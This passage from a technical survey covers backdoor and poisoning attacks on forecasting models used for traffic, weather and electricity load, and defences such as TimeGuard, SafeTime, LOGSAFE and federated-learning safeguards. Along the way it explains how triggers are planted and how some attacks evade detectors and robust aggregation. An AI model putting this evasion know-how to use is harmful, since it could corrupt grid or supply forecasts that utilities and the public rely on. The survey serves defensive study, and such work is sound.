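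Two other attacks from 2026 mainly change how the attacker chooses what to poison. DEBA-MTS trains an autoencoder, a network that compresses data and then rebuilds it, and uses the rebuilding error to select channels and stretches of history. It then inserts one fixed trigger with BackTime's pattern. IFBA selects channels and moments by how consistent their frequencies are, and generates a trigger suited to the surrounding data. Obioma and colleagues tested both on FEDformer, the network that most of these attacks use as their surrogate. The implanted effects ranged from 0.600 to 0.998 for DEBA-MTS and from 0.577 to 0.961 for IFBA. Both attacks often had almost no effect on some other networks, such as Informer, so they may fail if the attacker guesses the victim's model wrongly.

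### What anomaly detectors and older defences find

In two studies, anomaly detectors performed poorly at finding the altered points in poisoned training data. Lin and colleagues trained two detectors on clean data and applied them to BackTime's poisoned training sets. The AUC, which is the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen altered point higher than a randomly chosen unaltered one, ranged from 0.50 to 0.65. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. Liu and colleagues obtained 0.49 to 0.53 for TDBA with one of the same detectors.

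Xiang and colleagues had somewhat more success against BackTime at the longer forecast length. On three electricity transformer datasets, the two detectors reached average AUCs of 0.60 to 0.80, which is still too low to be useful in practice. When set to raise false alarms on 5% of unaltered data, they caught at most about 13% of BackTime's alterations on average. The same detectors easily found a crude shift of three standard deviations in most of the datasets, so they miss BackTime's alterations because those resemble normal data.

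In *TIMEGUARD*, Nguyen, Liang and colleagues (2026) adapted thirteen defences from classification, where a model sorts inputs into categories, and tested them on traffic, weather and electricity transformer data. Ten of the defences act on the training data, the training process or the finished model. The table shows how they performed against BackTime on PEMS03, averaged over three networks. A good defence keeps the triggered forecast far from the attacker's pattern without raising the error on clean inputs.

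| Defence | Gap between triggered forecast and attacker's pattern (higher is better) | Error on clean inputs (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.2 | 17.6 |
| Removing suspicious windows (three methods) | 14.0–15.2 | 18.6–18.7 |
| Separating windows by training loss (two methods) | 14.5–15.9 | 18.8–19.2 |
| Reconstructing the trigger (one method) | 14.4 | 18.4 |
| Repairing the trained model with clean data (three methods) | 18.2–19.7 | 18.6–18.9 |
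| Training with the help of clean data (one method) | 22.4 | 19.0 |
| TimeGuard | 39.3 | 18.0 |

Methods that remove suspicious windows fail because they score all the channels in a window together. If an attacker poisons 107 of 358 road sensors, the other 251 dominate the window's score. Even a filter that found the poisoned windows would discard a lot of clean data with them. Nguyen and colleagues found the same dilution in the method that tries to reconstruct the trigger, which spread the reconstructed trigger across channels the attacker had never touched.

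Loss-based methods rely on poisoned examples standing out early in training. In classification, a model often learns a trigger much faster than it learns the clean examples, so the poisoned ones quickly have an unusually low loss (the error that training tries to reduce). In the forecasting tests, the losses of poisoned and clean windows became almost the same within a few passes through the data. Nguyen and colleagues suggest two reasons. The first is that a forecast can be nearly right, whereas a category is either right or wrong. The second is that the windows overlap, so many contain only a fragment of the alteration, which makes the distinction between poisoned and clean less clear.

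The other three defences check each input while the model is in use. The best of them averaged an AUC of 0.55. They were also slow, and one took 278 seconds to process 200 traffic inputs that the model alone handled in 2.5 seconds.

Fine-tuning a model on clean data, which means continuing its training on that data, can weaken a backdoor, but an owner may need a lot of data. Xiang and colleagues fine-tuned models that had the BadTime backdoor. Using 5% of the original training data removed between 18% and 52% of the backdoor's effect, depending on the dataset, and using half removed 86–95%. An owner with that much trustworthy historical data might do better to train a new model on it.

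### TimeGuard's pool of trusted windows

TimeGuard needs no clean data. Its main change is to judge each channel of each window separately, so that training can leave out a window's suspicious channels and keep the rest. Without this change, the method failed completely in the researchers' tests.

TimeGuard starts with a small pool of windows that pass two tests. For the first, it trains a second model to reconstruct earlier readings from later ones. The attacker has built a link from trigger to pattern into the data but has not tried to make the reverse link natural, so poisoned windows should be harder to reconstruct this way. TimeGuard keeps the fifth of the windows with the lowest error. The second test measures how closely each window resembles its nearest neighbours, giving most weight to the readings around the start of the forecast. Nguyen and colleagues show mathematically, for a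 simplified forecaster, that a backdoor works better when the poisoned windows are tightly clustered, so TimeGuard keeps the fifth that are least like their neighbours.

The forecaster first trains for ten passes on a pool of windows that pass both tests. Over the next 90 passes, the pool grows to half of all windows. Added windows must have a low training loss and must also differ from the windows still outside the pool, since selecting on low loss alone would let the poisoned windows back in.

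On PEMS03, TimeGuard widened the gap between the triggered forecast and the attacker's pattern from 14.2 to 39.3, but increased error on clean data by 2.5%. Training took 58% longer than without a defence. The method also gave substantial protection when the attacker poisoned every channel, where comparing channels with one another would not help. However, a forecast that is far from the attacker's pattern may still be far from true demand.

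The electricity result is much weaker. On the transformer readings, TimeGuard widened the gap under BackTime from 0.81 to 1.44, about the same as the best older defence, and raised the clean error by 14%. This may be because electricity use repeats from day to day, so clean windows also have close neighbours, and a method that tends to keep unusual windows will discard many of them.

### Why the planted answers give the attacker away

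SafeTime, a defence that Obioma and colleagues published in November 2026, looks for evidence of poisoning in the readings that follow the trigger, not in the trigger itself. An attacker can vary the trigger or hide it among genuine fluctuations, but those readings must still train the model to produce a different forecast.

The argument is simplest for a model fitted by minimising squared errors. With enough data, such a model forecasts the average of the outcomes that followed similar histories. Take a history *X* that contains the trigger. Let *g*(*X*) be the average of what would naturally have followed it, *d*(*X*) the average change the attacker makes to those outcomes, and *f*(*X*) the trained model's forecast. Then, as Obioma and colleagues prove,

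$$f(X)=g(X)+d(X)$$

The backdoor therefore shifts the forecast by exactly the average change in the planted answers, so changes that average to zero don't shift it.

Suppose demand after the trigger would normally be 500 MW. If an attacker plants values of 510, 520 and 530 MW after three appearances of the trigger, the average rises by 20 MW and the model learns to forecast 520 MW. Varying the planted values doesn't hide the shift, because the variation averages out. If the attacker plants 480 MW as often as 520 MW, the average stays at 500 MW and the model learns no backdoor. More poisoned examples make the backdoor easier to learn, but they also give the defender more evidence of it.

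The neural networks in these studies, however, mostly minimise a different error measure, for which the model learns something between an average and a median. The attacker must still shift that value, and SafeTime worked about as well in most tests with other error measures. An attacker could also make the shift depend on the situation, for example by planting higher values after a rise and lower values after a fall. The changes then average to zero overall, but not for a given history. When Obioma and colleagues tested this attack, SafeTime found all the poisoned channels in the traffic data and 95 of 96 in the electricity data. Where the model had learned the backdoor, SafeTime reduced its effect from at least 0.552 to at most 0.049.

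### Comparing the same time on other days

The defender doesn't know where the triggers are and cannot observe what would naturally have happened. SafeTime looks instead for shapes that recur more often than the daily cycle can explain. It begins with movements that are unusual for their time of day, either in one channel or in a group of channels that tend to move together. It averages the shapes around those moments into a template *q* and calculates how well each channel *c* matches it. It then moves each moment to the same time on a randomly chosen other day and calculates the match again, 200 times over. The measure is the difference

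$$\Gamma_c=A_c(\mathcal{B},q)-\mathbb{E}\left[A_c(S_d(\mathcal{B}),q)\right]$$

where *A* is the average match, 𝓑 the set of suspicious moments, *S*ᵈ(𝓑) the same moments shifted by whole days, and 𝔼 the average over the random shifts.

A morning rise in traffic matches the template on both the suspicious days and the other days, so the difference is small. A hump that an attacker planted at 7 a.m. on scattered dates matches only on those dates. In the poisoned data, the planted patterns in a channel had a median correlation of 1.000 with one another. Clean stretches at the same time on other days had a median correlation of at most 0.004 in the traffic and weather data, but a higher one in the electricity data, where one day looks much like the next.

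SafeTime takes several precautions against flagging clean channels. It builds the template for each test from the other channels in the group, so a channel is not matched against its own peculiarities. It compares each channel's score with the scores of channels outside the group. It also predicts the suspected channel from unsuspected ones and checks whether the strange shape remains in the residual. A separate test compares a channel only with its own past, to detect attacks that poison a single channel.

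In the final step, relabelling, SafeTime replaces every training answer in a flagged channel with an estimate from the unflagged channels at the same moment. Suppose a suspect meter C normally reads 0.4 times meter A plus 0.6 times meter B. If A reads 510 MW and B reads 480 MW after a trigger, the new answer for C is 492 MW instead of the attacker's 520 MW. The trigger stays in the history, but ordinary demand now follows it, so when the owner trains the forecaster as usual, the model learns to ignore the trigger.

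### How well SafeTime works, and what it costs

Obioma and colleagues tested SafeTime on three traffic datasets, a weather dataset and the electricity use of 321 customers. SafeTime found 2,759 of the 2,765 channels poisoned by BackTime and TDBA, or 99.8%. It reduced BackTime's mean implanted effect from 0.644 to 0.013. The effect would still have been 0.011 if SafeTime had been given the exact channels and readings the attacker changed, so better detection could have reduced it very little further. For TDBA, the effect fell from 0.185 to 0.030. For DEBA-MTS and IFBA, the remaining effect was at most 0.096, except for IFBA on the iTransformer network, where it was up to 0.124.

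In the same tests, BackTime still had an effect of 0.181 under TimeGuard, and TDBA had an effect of 0.211. SafeTime's developers ran this comparison, although they used TimeGuard's official code and published settings. Against BackTime, the two defences performed similarly on traffic data but very differently on weather data.

The researchers then gave an attacker SafeTime's code, its settings and the exact data the defender would receive. The attacker could test each poisoned dataset against the defence and redesign whatever it flagged. SafeTime still found 351 of the 352 poisoned channels, missing only one electricity customer. When the attacker restored the other 95 poisoned customers to their true values and left only this one poisoned, the backdoor survived almost intact, with an effect of 0.495 or 0.559 depending on the version of the attack.

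The researchers describe this as an attack that lost 95 of its 96 channels. The forecast errors for the customer on the remaining channel are around a hundred times the average for the full set of poisoned customers, which suggests that this customer uses far more electricity than most. One such channel may be enough for an attacker who wants to overload a single substation. SafeTime's developers also seem to have designed the only attacks aimed specifically at it so far, and outsiders may find better ones.

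SafeTime's main drawback is false flags, because it replaces clean data in every channel it wrongly flags. The table shows its effect when all the data is clean, so every flag is false.

| Clean dataset | Channels | Channels that the others predict at least moderately well (*R*² of 0.5 or more) | False flags | Average change in forecast error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEMS03 traffic | 358 | 100% | 2 | +0.19% |
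| PEMS04 traffic | 307 | 99% | 0 | +0.22% |
| PEMS08 traffic | 170 | 98% | 3 | −0.54% |
| Weather | 21 | 81% | 8 | +4.40% |
| Electricity | 321 | 98% | 3 | −0.13% |

*R*² is the share of a channel's variation that the prediction accounts for. With hundreds of similar channels, a few false flags do almost no harm. The weather dataset has only 21 channels, some of which have little in common with the rest, and SafeTime flagged eight of them. The change in error also varied widely around the average, and one network's error rose by 37%.

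On poisoned data, SafeTime usually lowered the error on clean inputs, by an average of 8.0% for BackTime and 3.9% for TDBA, because relabelling also repaired some of the damage from the poisoning. But when DEBA-MTS poisoned six of the weather channels, SafeTime flagged those six and nine clean ones, which left only six channels from which to reconstruct fifteen, and the forecast error tripled. With IFBA, the error rose by 5–32% on four of the five datasets. An owner should therefore compare forecasts with and without relabelling before adopting it, preferably on trusted data.

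SafeTime needs comparatively little computation. It took about one to thirteen minutes per dataset on a single processor core, and the owner needs to run it only once, however many models they train on the result.

### When most channels are poisoned or unrelated

SafeTime assumes that the attacker has poisoned a minority of the channels. Obioma and colleagues tested this assumption by poisoning half of them with BackTime. In nearly every case, SafeTime still found at least 98.8% of the poisoned channels and left an effect of no more than 0.093. The exception was an attack designed for a network called PatchTST and run on the electricity data. SafeTime found only one of the 160 poisoned customers, and the effect stayed at 0.949. This failure matters to utilities because an intruder in the system that collects meter readings could alter every channel as easily as half of them, leaving no clean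 channels to use for reconstruction.

SafeTime also needs channels that predict one another, such as road sensors along the same motorway or households that respond to the same weather. Retail and freight data may be much less suitable. Demand for a spare part that sells twice a month has little connection with demand for other products, and a depot's volume may depend on one large customer's contract. SafeTime might still detect poisoning in such a channel, but its reconstructed answers would be poor. Its five test datasets include neither sales nor parcel volumes.

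Detection also depends on how the planted changes recur. In one set of tests, the attacker poisoned the traffic channels at different times instead of all together, and SafeTime found only 51 to 88 of the 107 poisoned channels. These attacks hardly worked, though, with implanted effects of 0.039 to 0.048 before any defence. An attack on a single traffic channel, with few poisoned moments and a weak trigger, escaped detection and had an effect of 0.135. Most of the attacks that evaded SafeTime in these tests were weak, but the attack on the electricity customer is an important exception.

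Legitimate data can contain similar recurring patterns. A promotion may lift sales of several products together on scattered dates, and demand response may lower the load of several factories on a few hot afternoons. Both would look much like a planted pattern, because the same shape appears in several channels but not at the same time of day on other days. If SafeTime flagged them, it would replace their recorded outcomes with estimates from products or factories that did not take part, and the next model would underestimate the effect of a promotion. Before accepting the relabelled data, the owner could compare the flagged dates with a calendar of known events.

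None of these experiments spread the poisoning over several retrainings. SafeTime needs at least three suspicious moments to test a channel or group, so an attacker who plants one or two a week might evade a check of only the latest week's data. Running SafeTime on the whole training history at each retraining would let evidence accumulate as the attacker adds poisoned data.

A company that forecasts a single series would lose most of this protection. Without the comparison between channels, SafeTime found only 915 of the 2,765 poisoned channels in its main tests. Without the comparison of each channel's score with the scores of others, its false flags on the poisoned data rose from 124 to 965. The company could still test its series against the series' own past, but SafeTime sets the threshold for that test by comparing several channels, so the company would need another way to set it.

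Relabelling in its present form would be impossible with only one series. The series' own average for each time of day could be used instead, but it is much less accurate. In the electricity data, this average accounts for 68.5% of the variation in a typical channel, compared with 92.7% for a prediction from the other customers. In the weather data, it accounts for only 8%. A utility that forecasts one regional total can avoid the problem by keeping the separate zone or substation readings that make up the total, provided an intruder cannot alter them all at once. A shop with one product history and no related records cannot do this.

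## Poisoning a model that many sites train together

SafeTime and TimeGuard need all the training records in one place, but some forecasting projects avoid pooling them. Household electricity readings reveal when people are at home and which appliances they use, and companies in the same supply chain rarely want to share sales data with one another. In federated learning, each site sends a server only its model parameters, so the server's operator cannot inspect the records for signs of poisoning.

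### One false update among two sites and among twenty

Training proceeds in rounds. The server sends the current parameters to every site. Each site adjusts them to fit its own records, often in several passes through the data, and sends the result back. The server averages what it receives and sends out the average to start the next round. With *N* sites, and *w*ᵢ for the parameters from site *i*, the simplest average is

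$$w_{\text{global}}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}w_i$$

Manzoor, Shabiar and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Federated Learning*, use a version that gives more weight to sites with more records:

$$w_{\text{global}}=\frac{\sum_i n_i w_i}{\sum_i n_i}$$

where *n*ᵢ is the number of records at site *i*. If the sites report these numbers themselves, an attacker can gain influence by overstating one.

Suppose one of the parameters is the rise in load per degree of temperature. Honest sites send a value of 2 and an attacker sends 6. With two sites, the average is 4, so the shared model predicts twice the correct rise in load per degree. With 20 sites, the average is (19 × 2 + 6) / 20 = 2.2, only 10% too high. However, an attacker who knows there are 20 sites can bring the average back up to 4 by sending 42 instead of 6.

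### False data and false parameters

An attacker who tampers with a site's meter poisons its data. The site's software still trains normally on the false records, so those records limit how wrong its update can be. To produce a value of 42, they would have to show load rising 21 times as steeply as it really does. An attacker who controls the training software can send any parameters without changing the records, which researchers call model poisoning.

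Zhang and Sikdar (2025), in *Targeted Adversarial Poisoning Attack Against Robust Aggregation in Federated Learning*, also argue that data poisoning has limited success because the attacker does not directly control the parameters. *Intelligent Attacks and Defense Methods in Federated Learning-enabled Energy-Efficient Wireless Networks* (2025) compares the two methods in a simulated wireless network where three of the 20 participants are attackers. False parameters did more damage than false data in that simulation. A customer can poison data by tampering with one meter, but sending false parameters requires malware on the device that trains the model, or an insider at a participating company.

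### Twenty Australian homes in pairs

Sievers, Kumbhani and colleagues (2026), in *Towards secure federated learning for energy forecasting under adversarial attacks*, tested data poisoning on 20 homes from a public dataset of half-hourly meter readings in New South Wales. Neural networks forecast each home's load, solar output and net demand (load minus solar output). The homes trained in pairs for three rounds, with one attacker in each pair. The attacker altered its own energy readings but not the weather or calendar data.

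In the random version of the attack, the attacker adds a random amount to every reading, up to a set limit in either direction. In the learned version, a second neural network generates the amounts. The attacker first trains a surrogate forecaster on clean data, then trains the second network to generate additions that raise the surrogate's error as much as possible, with a penalty for large additions.

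The table shows how much the forecast error rose at the homes with unaltered data. The measure is the root mean squared error (RMSE), which gives large errors extra weight.

| Limit on each alteration (normalised units) | Load, random | Load, learned | Solar, random | Solar, learned | Net demand, random | Net demand, learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | +4% | +20% | +10% | +41% | +7% | +25% |
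| 0.6 | +14% | +26% | +26% | +93% | +22% | +49% |
| 0.9 | +20% | +46% | +41% | +131% | +27% | +27% |

Sievers and colleagues suggest that random alterations partly cancel out when the server averages the updates, whereas learned ones push the model in a consistent direction. They also suggest that solar forecasts suffer most because solar output follows a similar curve across homes, so an alteration that misleads one model misleads the others. At the highest limit, the learned attack raised the load error by 62% in a basic network but by 38% in one that combines several small "expert" networks.

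These figures amount to a stress test. The researchers chose groups of two, in which one attacker is half the group, to expose the model to a strong attack. The alterations were also very large. The size of the errors suggests that normalised readings run from about 0 to 1. If so, a change of 0.9 covers nearly the whole range, and a simple check at the site could catch many of the altered readings.

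The study's equations also alter only the model's inputs, not the values it is trained to predict. An attacker who controlled the training software could do this, but one who tampered with a meter could not, because the meter's false readings would become both inputs and values to predict.

In a second experiment, the attackers altered only the readings between 10:30 and 12:30. Sievers and colleagues call this a backdoor with the time of day as its trigger. Unlike attackers who plant backdoors in a central training history, these attackers don't have to insert anything into the live data, because the trigger occurs every day. But the attack is closer to targeted poisoning, because it only makes the forecasts for those two hours less accurate and doesn't produce a forecast the attacker chose.

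At the highest limit, the learned version raised the error at unaltered homes during those two hours by 48% for solar, 26% for net demand and 9% for load. The load error at other times rose by only 2%, so the attack would be hard to see in the daily average. The solar error rose by 25% at other times, which would be much easier to notice.

### Larger groups, weighted averages and local retraining

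Sievers and colleagues then tested three defences, separately and together. The first enlarged each group from two homes to five, which cut the attacker's share from a half to a fifth. The second gave less weight to updates that performed badly on validation data. In the third, each home continued training the shared model on its own records for up to 50 passes. The table shows the error at unaltered homes under the strongest general poisoning, compared with an unattacked federated model.

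| Defence | Load, random | Load, learned | Solar, random | Solar, learned | Net demand, random | Net demand, learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | +20% | +46% | +41% | +131% | +27% | +27% |
| Groups of five | +3% | +1% | +19% | +35% | +6% | +9% |
| Weighted averaging | +17% | +4% | +17% | +2% | +23% | +4% |
| Local retraining | −11% | −11% | −1% | −2% | −13% | −13% |
| All three | −17% | −17% | +2% | +1% | −18% | −18% |

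Local retraining seems to more than undo the attack's damage, but the unattacked model used for comparison had no local retraining. A shared model usually improves when a home adapts it to its own habits, so a fairer comparison would retrain the unattacked model locally too. The results also don't include a model trained on one home's data alone, so they don't show how much the homes still gained from training together.

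Local retraining protects a site only if its own records are accurate and long enough to train on. A newly connected home has to rely on the shared model, and a home with a falsified history will retrain on the false readings. Local retraining also leaves the server's copy of the model poisoned.

Weighted averaging worked well against learned alterations but poorly against random ones. It also failed against the time-of-day attack on load, where the error during the two attacked hours was 13% above normal with the defence and 10% without it. This is probably because two hours are only a twelfth of the day and have little effect on a validation score that covers all hours.

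The defence also needs a clean validation set. Zhang and Sikdar point out that the server may not have one, and private training makes this more likely. A utility might recruit a few households with independently checked meters, but competing retailers may have no sales history that all of them are willing to share. Sievers and colleagues call for a trusted validation set when they explain the method, but they report that the weights in their experiment came from "local validation loss". If each site measures its own loss, a compromised site can falsely report a low one.

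### Fewer rounds, or no server at all

Manzoor and colleagues tried to limit the damage without detecting the attacker. They divided hourly load data from COMED, the Chicago-area utility, among ten sites. One site inverted some of its network's weights before sending them to the server, so the attack falsified model parameters rather than training data. Without the attack, the average MAPE across sites was 1.4%.

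The researchers kept total training at about 1,000 passes through each site's data but varied how many passes each site made before each round of averaging. With one pass per round and 1,000 rounds, the attack raised the MAPE to 92.3%. With ten passes per round and 100 rounds, the MAPE was 4.3%. Averaging less often also cut the data sent over the network by 90%.

The paper gives two reasons for the improvement. The attacker can send false parameters only once per round, so fewer rounds mean fewer attacks. Honest sites also train for longer after each attack, which gradually overwrites the false parameters. The main comparison changes both factors at once, so it can't separate their effects, but another result in the paper favours the second reason. With two passes per round, the MAPE under attack was 92.2% after 100 rounds and 68.1% after 500. If the settings were otherwise the same, the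 error was smaller despite five times as many attacks.

Even at its best, this defence left an error three times the normal level. It would also do little against an attacker who waits for the final round, because no honest training follows that round unless the sites retrain locally. An average error of 92% would be obvious on the first day, so the experiment provides little evidence about an attacker who sends small changes to avoid notice.

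In *Robustness Against Data Integrity Attacks in Decentralized Federated Load Forecasting*, Shabbir, Manzoor and colleagues (2024) removed the server. Sites passed their models directly to one another in one of three arrangements. In a line, each site sends its model to the next. In a ring, the last site also sends its model to the first. In a bus, each site sends its model to all the sites after it. The researchers divided each of three hourly load series from the US grid operator PJM among ten sites. An attacker at one site reversed the direction of its daily load pattern, so that rising demand appeared to fall.

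The table gives the average MAPE at the nine honest sites, calculated from the study's results, with the worst honest site in brackets.

| Arrangement | APE data | PJME data | COMED data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central server | 0.59% (1.49%) | 0.91% (2.51%) | 1.81% (3.95%) |
| Line | 0.13% (0.66%) | 0.13% (0.27%) | 0.28% (1.31%) |
| Ring | 0.57% (3.67%) | 0.57% (1.40%) | 0.81% (2.65%) |
| Bus | 0.26% (0.50%) | 0.33% (0.71%) | 0.23% (0.58%) |

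The line and the bus did better than the server on all three series. In the ring, the harm could move to a neighbouring site. On the APE data, the attacked site's error was only 0.48%, but its neighbour's was 3.67%.

The abstract's figures make decentralised training look better, with errors of 0.48%, 4.29% and 0.702% on the three series. These are errors at the attacked site, under different arrangements. The 0.702% is the bus result for APE, whereas the COMED errors were between 3.98% and 4.88%.

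Some of the other results are hard to believe. One honest site in the line had a MAPE of 0.0044%, which is less than 1 MW on a load of about 15,000 MW, while the study's model had an error of 2.71% even without an attack. Without attack-free results for the line, ring and bus, it isn't clear how much of their advantage comes from resisting the attack. These layouts also remove the one place where an operator could compare all the updates.

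### When an honest site looks like the attacker

Most other defences look for updates that differ from the rest. *Poisoning attacks against federated learning in load forecasting of smart energy* (Qureshi, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes some of the earliest work of this kind on load forecasting. According to Sievers and colleagues, simple attacks such as adding noise or reversing signs substantially reduced the accuracy of jointly trained neural networks. A defence based on spectral clustering, which groups items by similarity, made the networks much more robust.

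Zhang and Sikdar describe several general defences. Krum keeps the update closest to its nearest neighbours. A trimmed mean discards the highest and lowest values of each parameter before averaging, and clipping limits the size of an update. In the example with 20 sites, a trimmed mean would discard the attacker's 42 and give exactly 2. Their own attack evades a filter of this kind by keeping its false update close in size to honest ones.

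These methods can also exclude honest sites. Suppose the twentieth site is an honest district full of air conditioners, where load really rises by 6 per degree. The trimmed mean discards its value too, so the shared model learns nothing from the site with the most useful data on hot weather. *Federated Ensemble Forecasting Under Supply-Chain Market Volatility* (Puppala, 2026) makes the same point about trade, where a region hit by a commodity shock may send an unusual update containing exactly the information other regions will need in the next shock.

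*LOGSAFE* (Nguyen, An and colleagues, 2024) argues that poisoned models are harder to spot in forecasting than in image recognition, where most of these defences were developed. Honest image models tend to learn similar features for each category, so a poisoned one stands out, whereas honest forecasting models differ because their sites have different daily patterns, so a poisoned one can blend in. *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (2024) likewise found that differences between sites' data made malicious updates hard to identify during training.

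LOGSAFE therefore compares the sites' forecasts instead of their parameters. The server runs every site's model on the same clean histories and records the range of each model's forecasts. It groups sites with similar ranges, averages the limits within each group and takes the median across groups as the shared range. Each site's score is the share of its forecasts that fall within the shared range, averaged over the rounds so far. The server leaves out any site whose score is too far below the highest.

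The researchers tested LOGSAFE on hourly highway traffic volumes from 15 US states, divided among 100 sites. The models used five days of traffic to forecast the next 24 hours. Attackers changed some of the values the models were trained to predict to the opposite extreme, for example from very light traffic to very heavy. The mean squared error was 0.0014 with LOGSAFE and between 0.0126 and 0.2211 with the existing defences. When half the sites were malicious, the error was 0.0019 with LOGSAFE, below 0.007 with Krum and a median-based method, and between about 0.9 and 18 with the other defences.

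Attackers who knew how LOGSAFE worked and kept their forecasts within the shared range raised its error only from 0.0019 to 0.0026. This suggests that LOGSAFE can limit attacks meant to cause large errors everywhere. An attacker who wanted forecasts for hot afternoons to be 20% too low could probably stay within the range and still cause a shortage, and the tests didn't include that kind of attack.

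LOGSAFE also needs clean data at the server. Nguyen, An and colleagues require only unlabelled data, which would avoid considerable labelling work in image recognition. It makes little difference in forecasting, because the later values in a clean series serve as labels for the earlier ones. An operator with such a series could also use it to measure each site's forecast error directly.

### Encrypted updates

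*TS-Inverse* (2025) presents an attack designed to reconstruct training data from the parameter updates that sites send when they train a forecaster together, which is a good reason to encrypt those updates. But as Sievers and colleagues note, encryption protects an update only on its way to the server. It does not stop a compromised site from encrypting and sending false parameters.

Some encryption can help the attacker by hiding individual updates. With secure aggregation, the server receives only the sum of the updates. In the first example with 20 sites, it would receive a total of 44 and calculate an average of 2.2, but couldn't identify that one site had sent 6. It also couldn't use Krum, a trimmed mean or validation weights in their ordinary form, because they require the separate updates. *Privacy-Preserving Distributed Learning for Residential Short-Term Load Forecasting* (2024)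 combines secure aggregation with connections between sites that change during training, and reports that the combination is robust to poisoning.

### Joint training in logistics and traffic

Researchers have proposed joint forecasting for retailers and supply chains, but have published little about attacks on it. *PA-CFL* (2025) groups retailers with similar demand and says that this filters out unreliable participants. In Puppala's study, the server accepts an update only if its validation loss, size and drift score stay within set limits. Those limits might stop a crude attack, but the study doesn't focus on malicious participants, and its 124,800 weekly records are synthetic.

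Recent work on roads mostly examines risks other than poisoning or tasks other than forecasting. *FedeRICo* (2026) trains traffic forecasters for neighbouring parts of a road network, which exchange messages about conditions at their shared boundaries. Its security test concerns privacy and checks whether a compromised participant could reconstruct a neighbour's traffic data from those messages. *FedTrident* (2026) addresses poisoning by removing malicious vehicles from later training rounds and repairing the shared model, but that model classifies road conditions and does not forecast traffic.

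LOGSAFE's highway test is therefore the closest evidence for a carrier, though it concerns vehicle counts rather than parcels. Depots could differ from one another more than highways do, because one large customer can account for much of a depot's volume. That would make an honest depot harder to distinguish from an attacker.

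## Checking the history before each retraining

Most companies keep their training history in one place, so unlike the server in federated learning, they can examine the records before each retraining. A data team should first establish where each record came from and who has changed it since. Statistical checks should come last because they compare each value with the rest of the history, which an attacker may also have altered.

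### Origin and change records

A digital signature is a code that a device calculates from a reading and a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the reading has not changed since the device signed it. If a meter signs a reading of 4.2 kWh and an intruder changes it to 3.6 kWh in the database, the signature no longer matches. Signatures don't help if the customer tampers with the sensor or an intruder steals the key. They also don't expose a fake order from a real account, because the order would carry valid credentials.

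Many records, such as weather files and promotion calendars, arrive unsigned. The owner can still preserve the originals in append-only storage, where each correction becomes a new entry. An administrator might be able to bypass that restriction, so the owner can also store a hash of each day's records with another organisation. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters even one character of the records. Comparing hashes can reveal later changes, but not records that were already false when they arrived.

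Old records also change for legitimate reasons. Meters that lose their connection report late, and utilities correct billing errors months later. An alarm on every change would therefore sound constantly. A log that records the old and new values, who made the change, when and why is more useful. Before each retraining, the team can compare the new training table with the previous one and list every changed row that is older than the normal correction period.

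The team should then add up the changes separately for hot and cold days, for each hour and for holidays. In the earlier five-day example, the attacker's changes add up to zero overall, but to +10 on the hottest day and −10 on the coolest. Ordinary corrections would rarely follow this pattern across many days.

These comparisons can reveal that an intruder has edited stored history, even if the new values are plausible. They miss records that were already false when they arrived, including most slow poisoning.

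### Format rules, range rules and meter validation

Format rules flag duplicate rows, missing hours, wrong units and errors around clock changes. They are worth running even on data with valid signatures, because a one-hour shift in the timestamps moves the evening peak without changing any reading.

Range rules set limits on the values. *Load Forecasting in the Era of Smart Grids* (2025) uses two of them to clean load data. One compares each load with the loads just before and after it. The other compares it with the average for the same time of day over recent days, and treats it as abnormal if

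$$|L_{d,t}-\mu_t|>\delta_t$$

where *L* is the load on day *d* at time *t*, μ the recent average for that time and δ the allowed deviation.

Suppose the average load at 2 p.m. is 1,000 MW, the allowed deviation is 100 MW and the load may change by at most 80 MW from one hour to the next. A single false reading of 1,150 MW breaks both rules. An attacker can satisfy both by building up over a few hours to an 8% increase across the whole afternoon. On the first day of a heatwave, a true load of 1,120 MW breaks the rule based on the average. The average is also a rolling one, so an attacker can shift it gradually.

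Utilities already put meter readings through validation, estimation and editing (VEE), mainly to produce correct bills. Validation usually applies limits to high, low and zero readings, and compares the meter's running total with its interval readings. If the running total rises by 24 kWh in a day but the intervals add up to 22 kWh, something is wrong. Estimation fills short gaps with a straight line between neighbouring readings, and longer gaps with an average from similar days. Editing lets staff correct a value and record why.

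VEE catches many faults and some crude tampering. But an attacker who moves 2 kWh of recorded consumption from the afternoon to the night leaves the day's total correct. The afternoon forecast will be too low, but on a flat tariff the bill is still correct, so billing staff have no reason to question the readings.

### Comparing records with independent sources

A feeder is a power line that supplies one neighbourhood, and many utilities measure its total load at the substation. Suppose the 1,000 household meters on a feeder add up to 1,900 kW in one hour and the substation meter shows 2,000 kW. This 5% gap is normal if losses usually account for 4–6% of the feeder's load. If an intruder lowers every household reading by 10%, the total falls to 1,710 kW and the gap grows to 14.5%, far more than losses can explain. If the intruder lowers by 10% only the readings that make up a tenth of the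 household load, the gap is 5.95%, which is still within the normal range.

The team should make this comparison hour by hour, because offsetting changes don't show up in daily or monthly totals. It should also read the substation data from a separate system. If both sets of readings are in one database, an intruder can change them together.

Forecasters can compare weather records with a second source. *Assess the Impact and Evaluate the Response to Cybersecurity Issues (AIERCI)* (Yue, 2018) describes a tool from the US government's Brookhaven National Laboratory that takes an independent weather series as an input alongside the one used for forecasting. Without a second source, forecasters can roughly check temperature records against load. *A load-based temperature prediction model for anomaly detection* (Sobhani, 2017) predicts temperature from load, the reverse of the usual forecast.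 An attacker could evade this check by altering temperature and load consistently.

A distributor can compare orders with deliveries. Suppose a shop's order history shows 560 cases in a month, of which the shop cancelled 60 and the distributor could not fill 20. Deliveries should come to 480 cases, apart from orders still on their way. If the signed delivery notes show only 420, 60 cases are unexplained. An insider could hide this gap by recording 80 unfilled cases instead of 20, since nothing leaves the warehouse when an order goes unfilled. None of these comparisons would detect staged demand.

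### How load-data detectors work

A statistical detector predicts each past value from other values, such as the same hour on nearby days, the temperature and the neighbouring hours. If the recorded value differs too much from the prediction, the detector flags it and often replaces it with the prediction. Suppose the prediction is 1,000 MW and the detector allows a difference of 90 MW. It would flag a record of 1,120 MW and could replace it with 1,000 MW, but it would leave a record of 1,070 MW in the history.

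The method works best on isolated errors. If an attacker raises the values for ten consecutive hours by 20%, each value in the middle looks consistent with its neighbours, which are also false, and only the first and last stand out.

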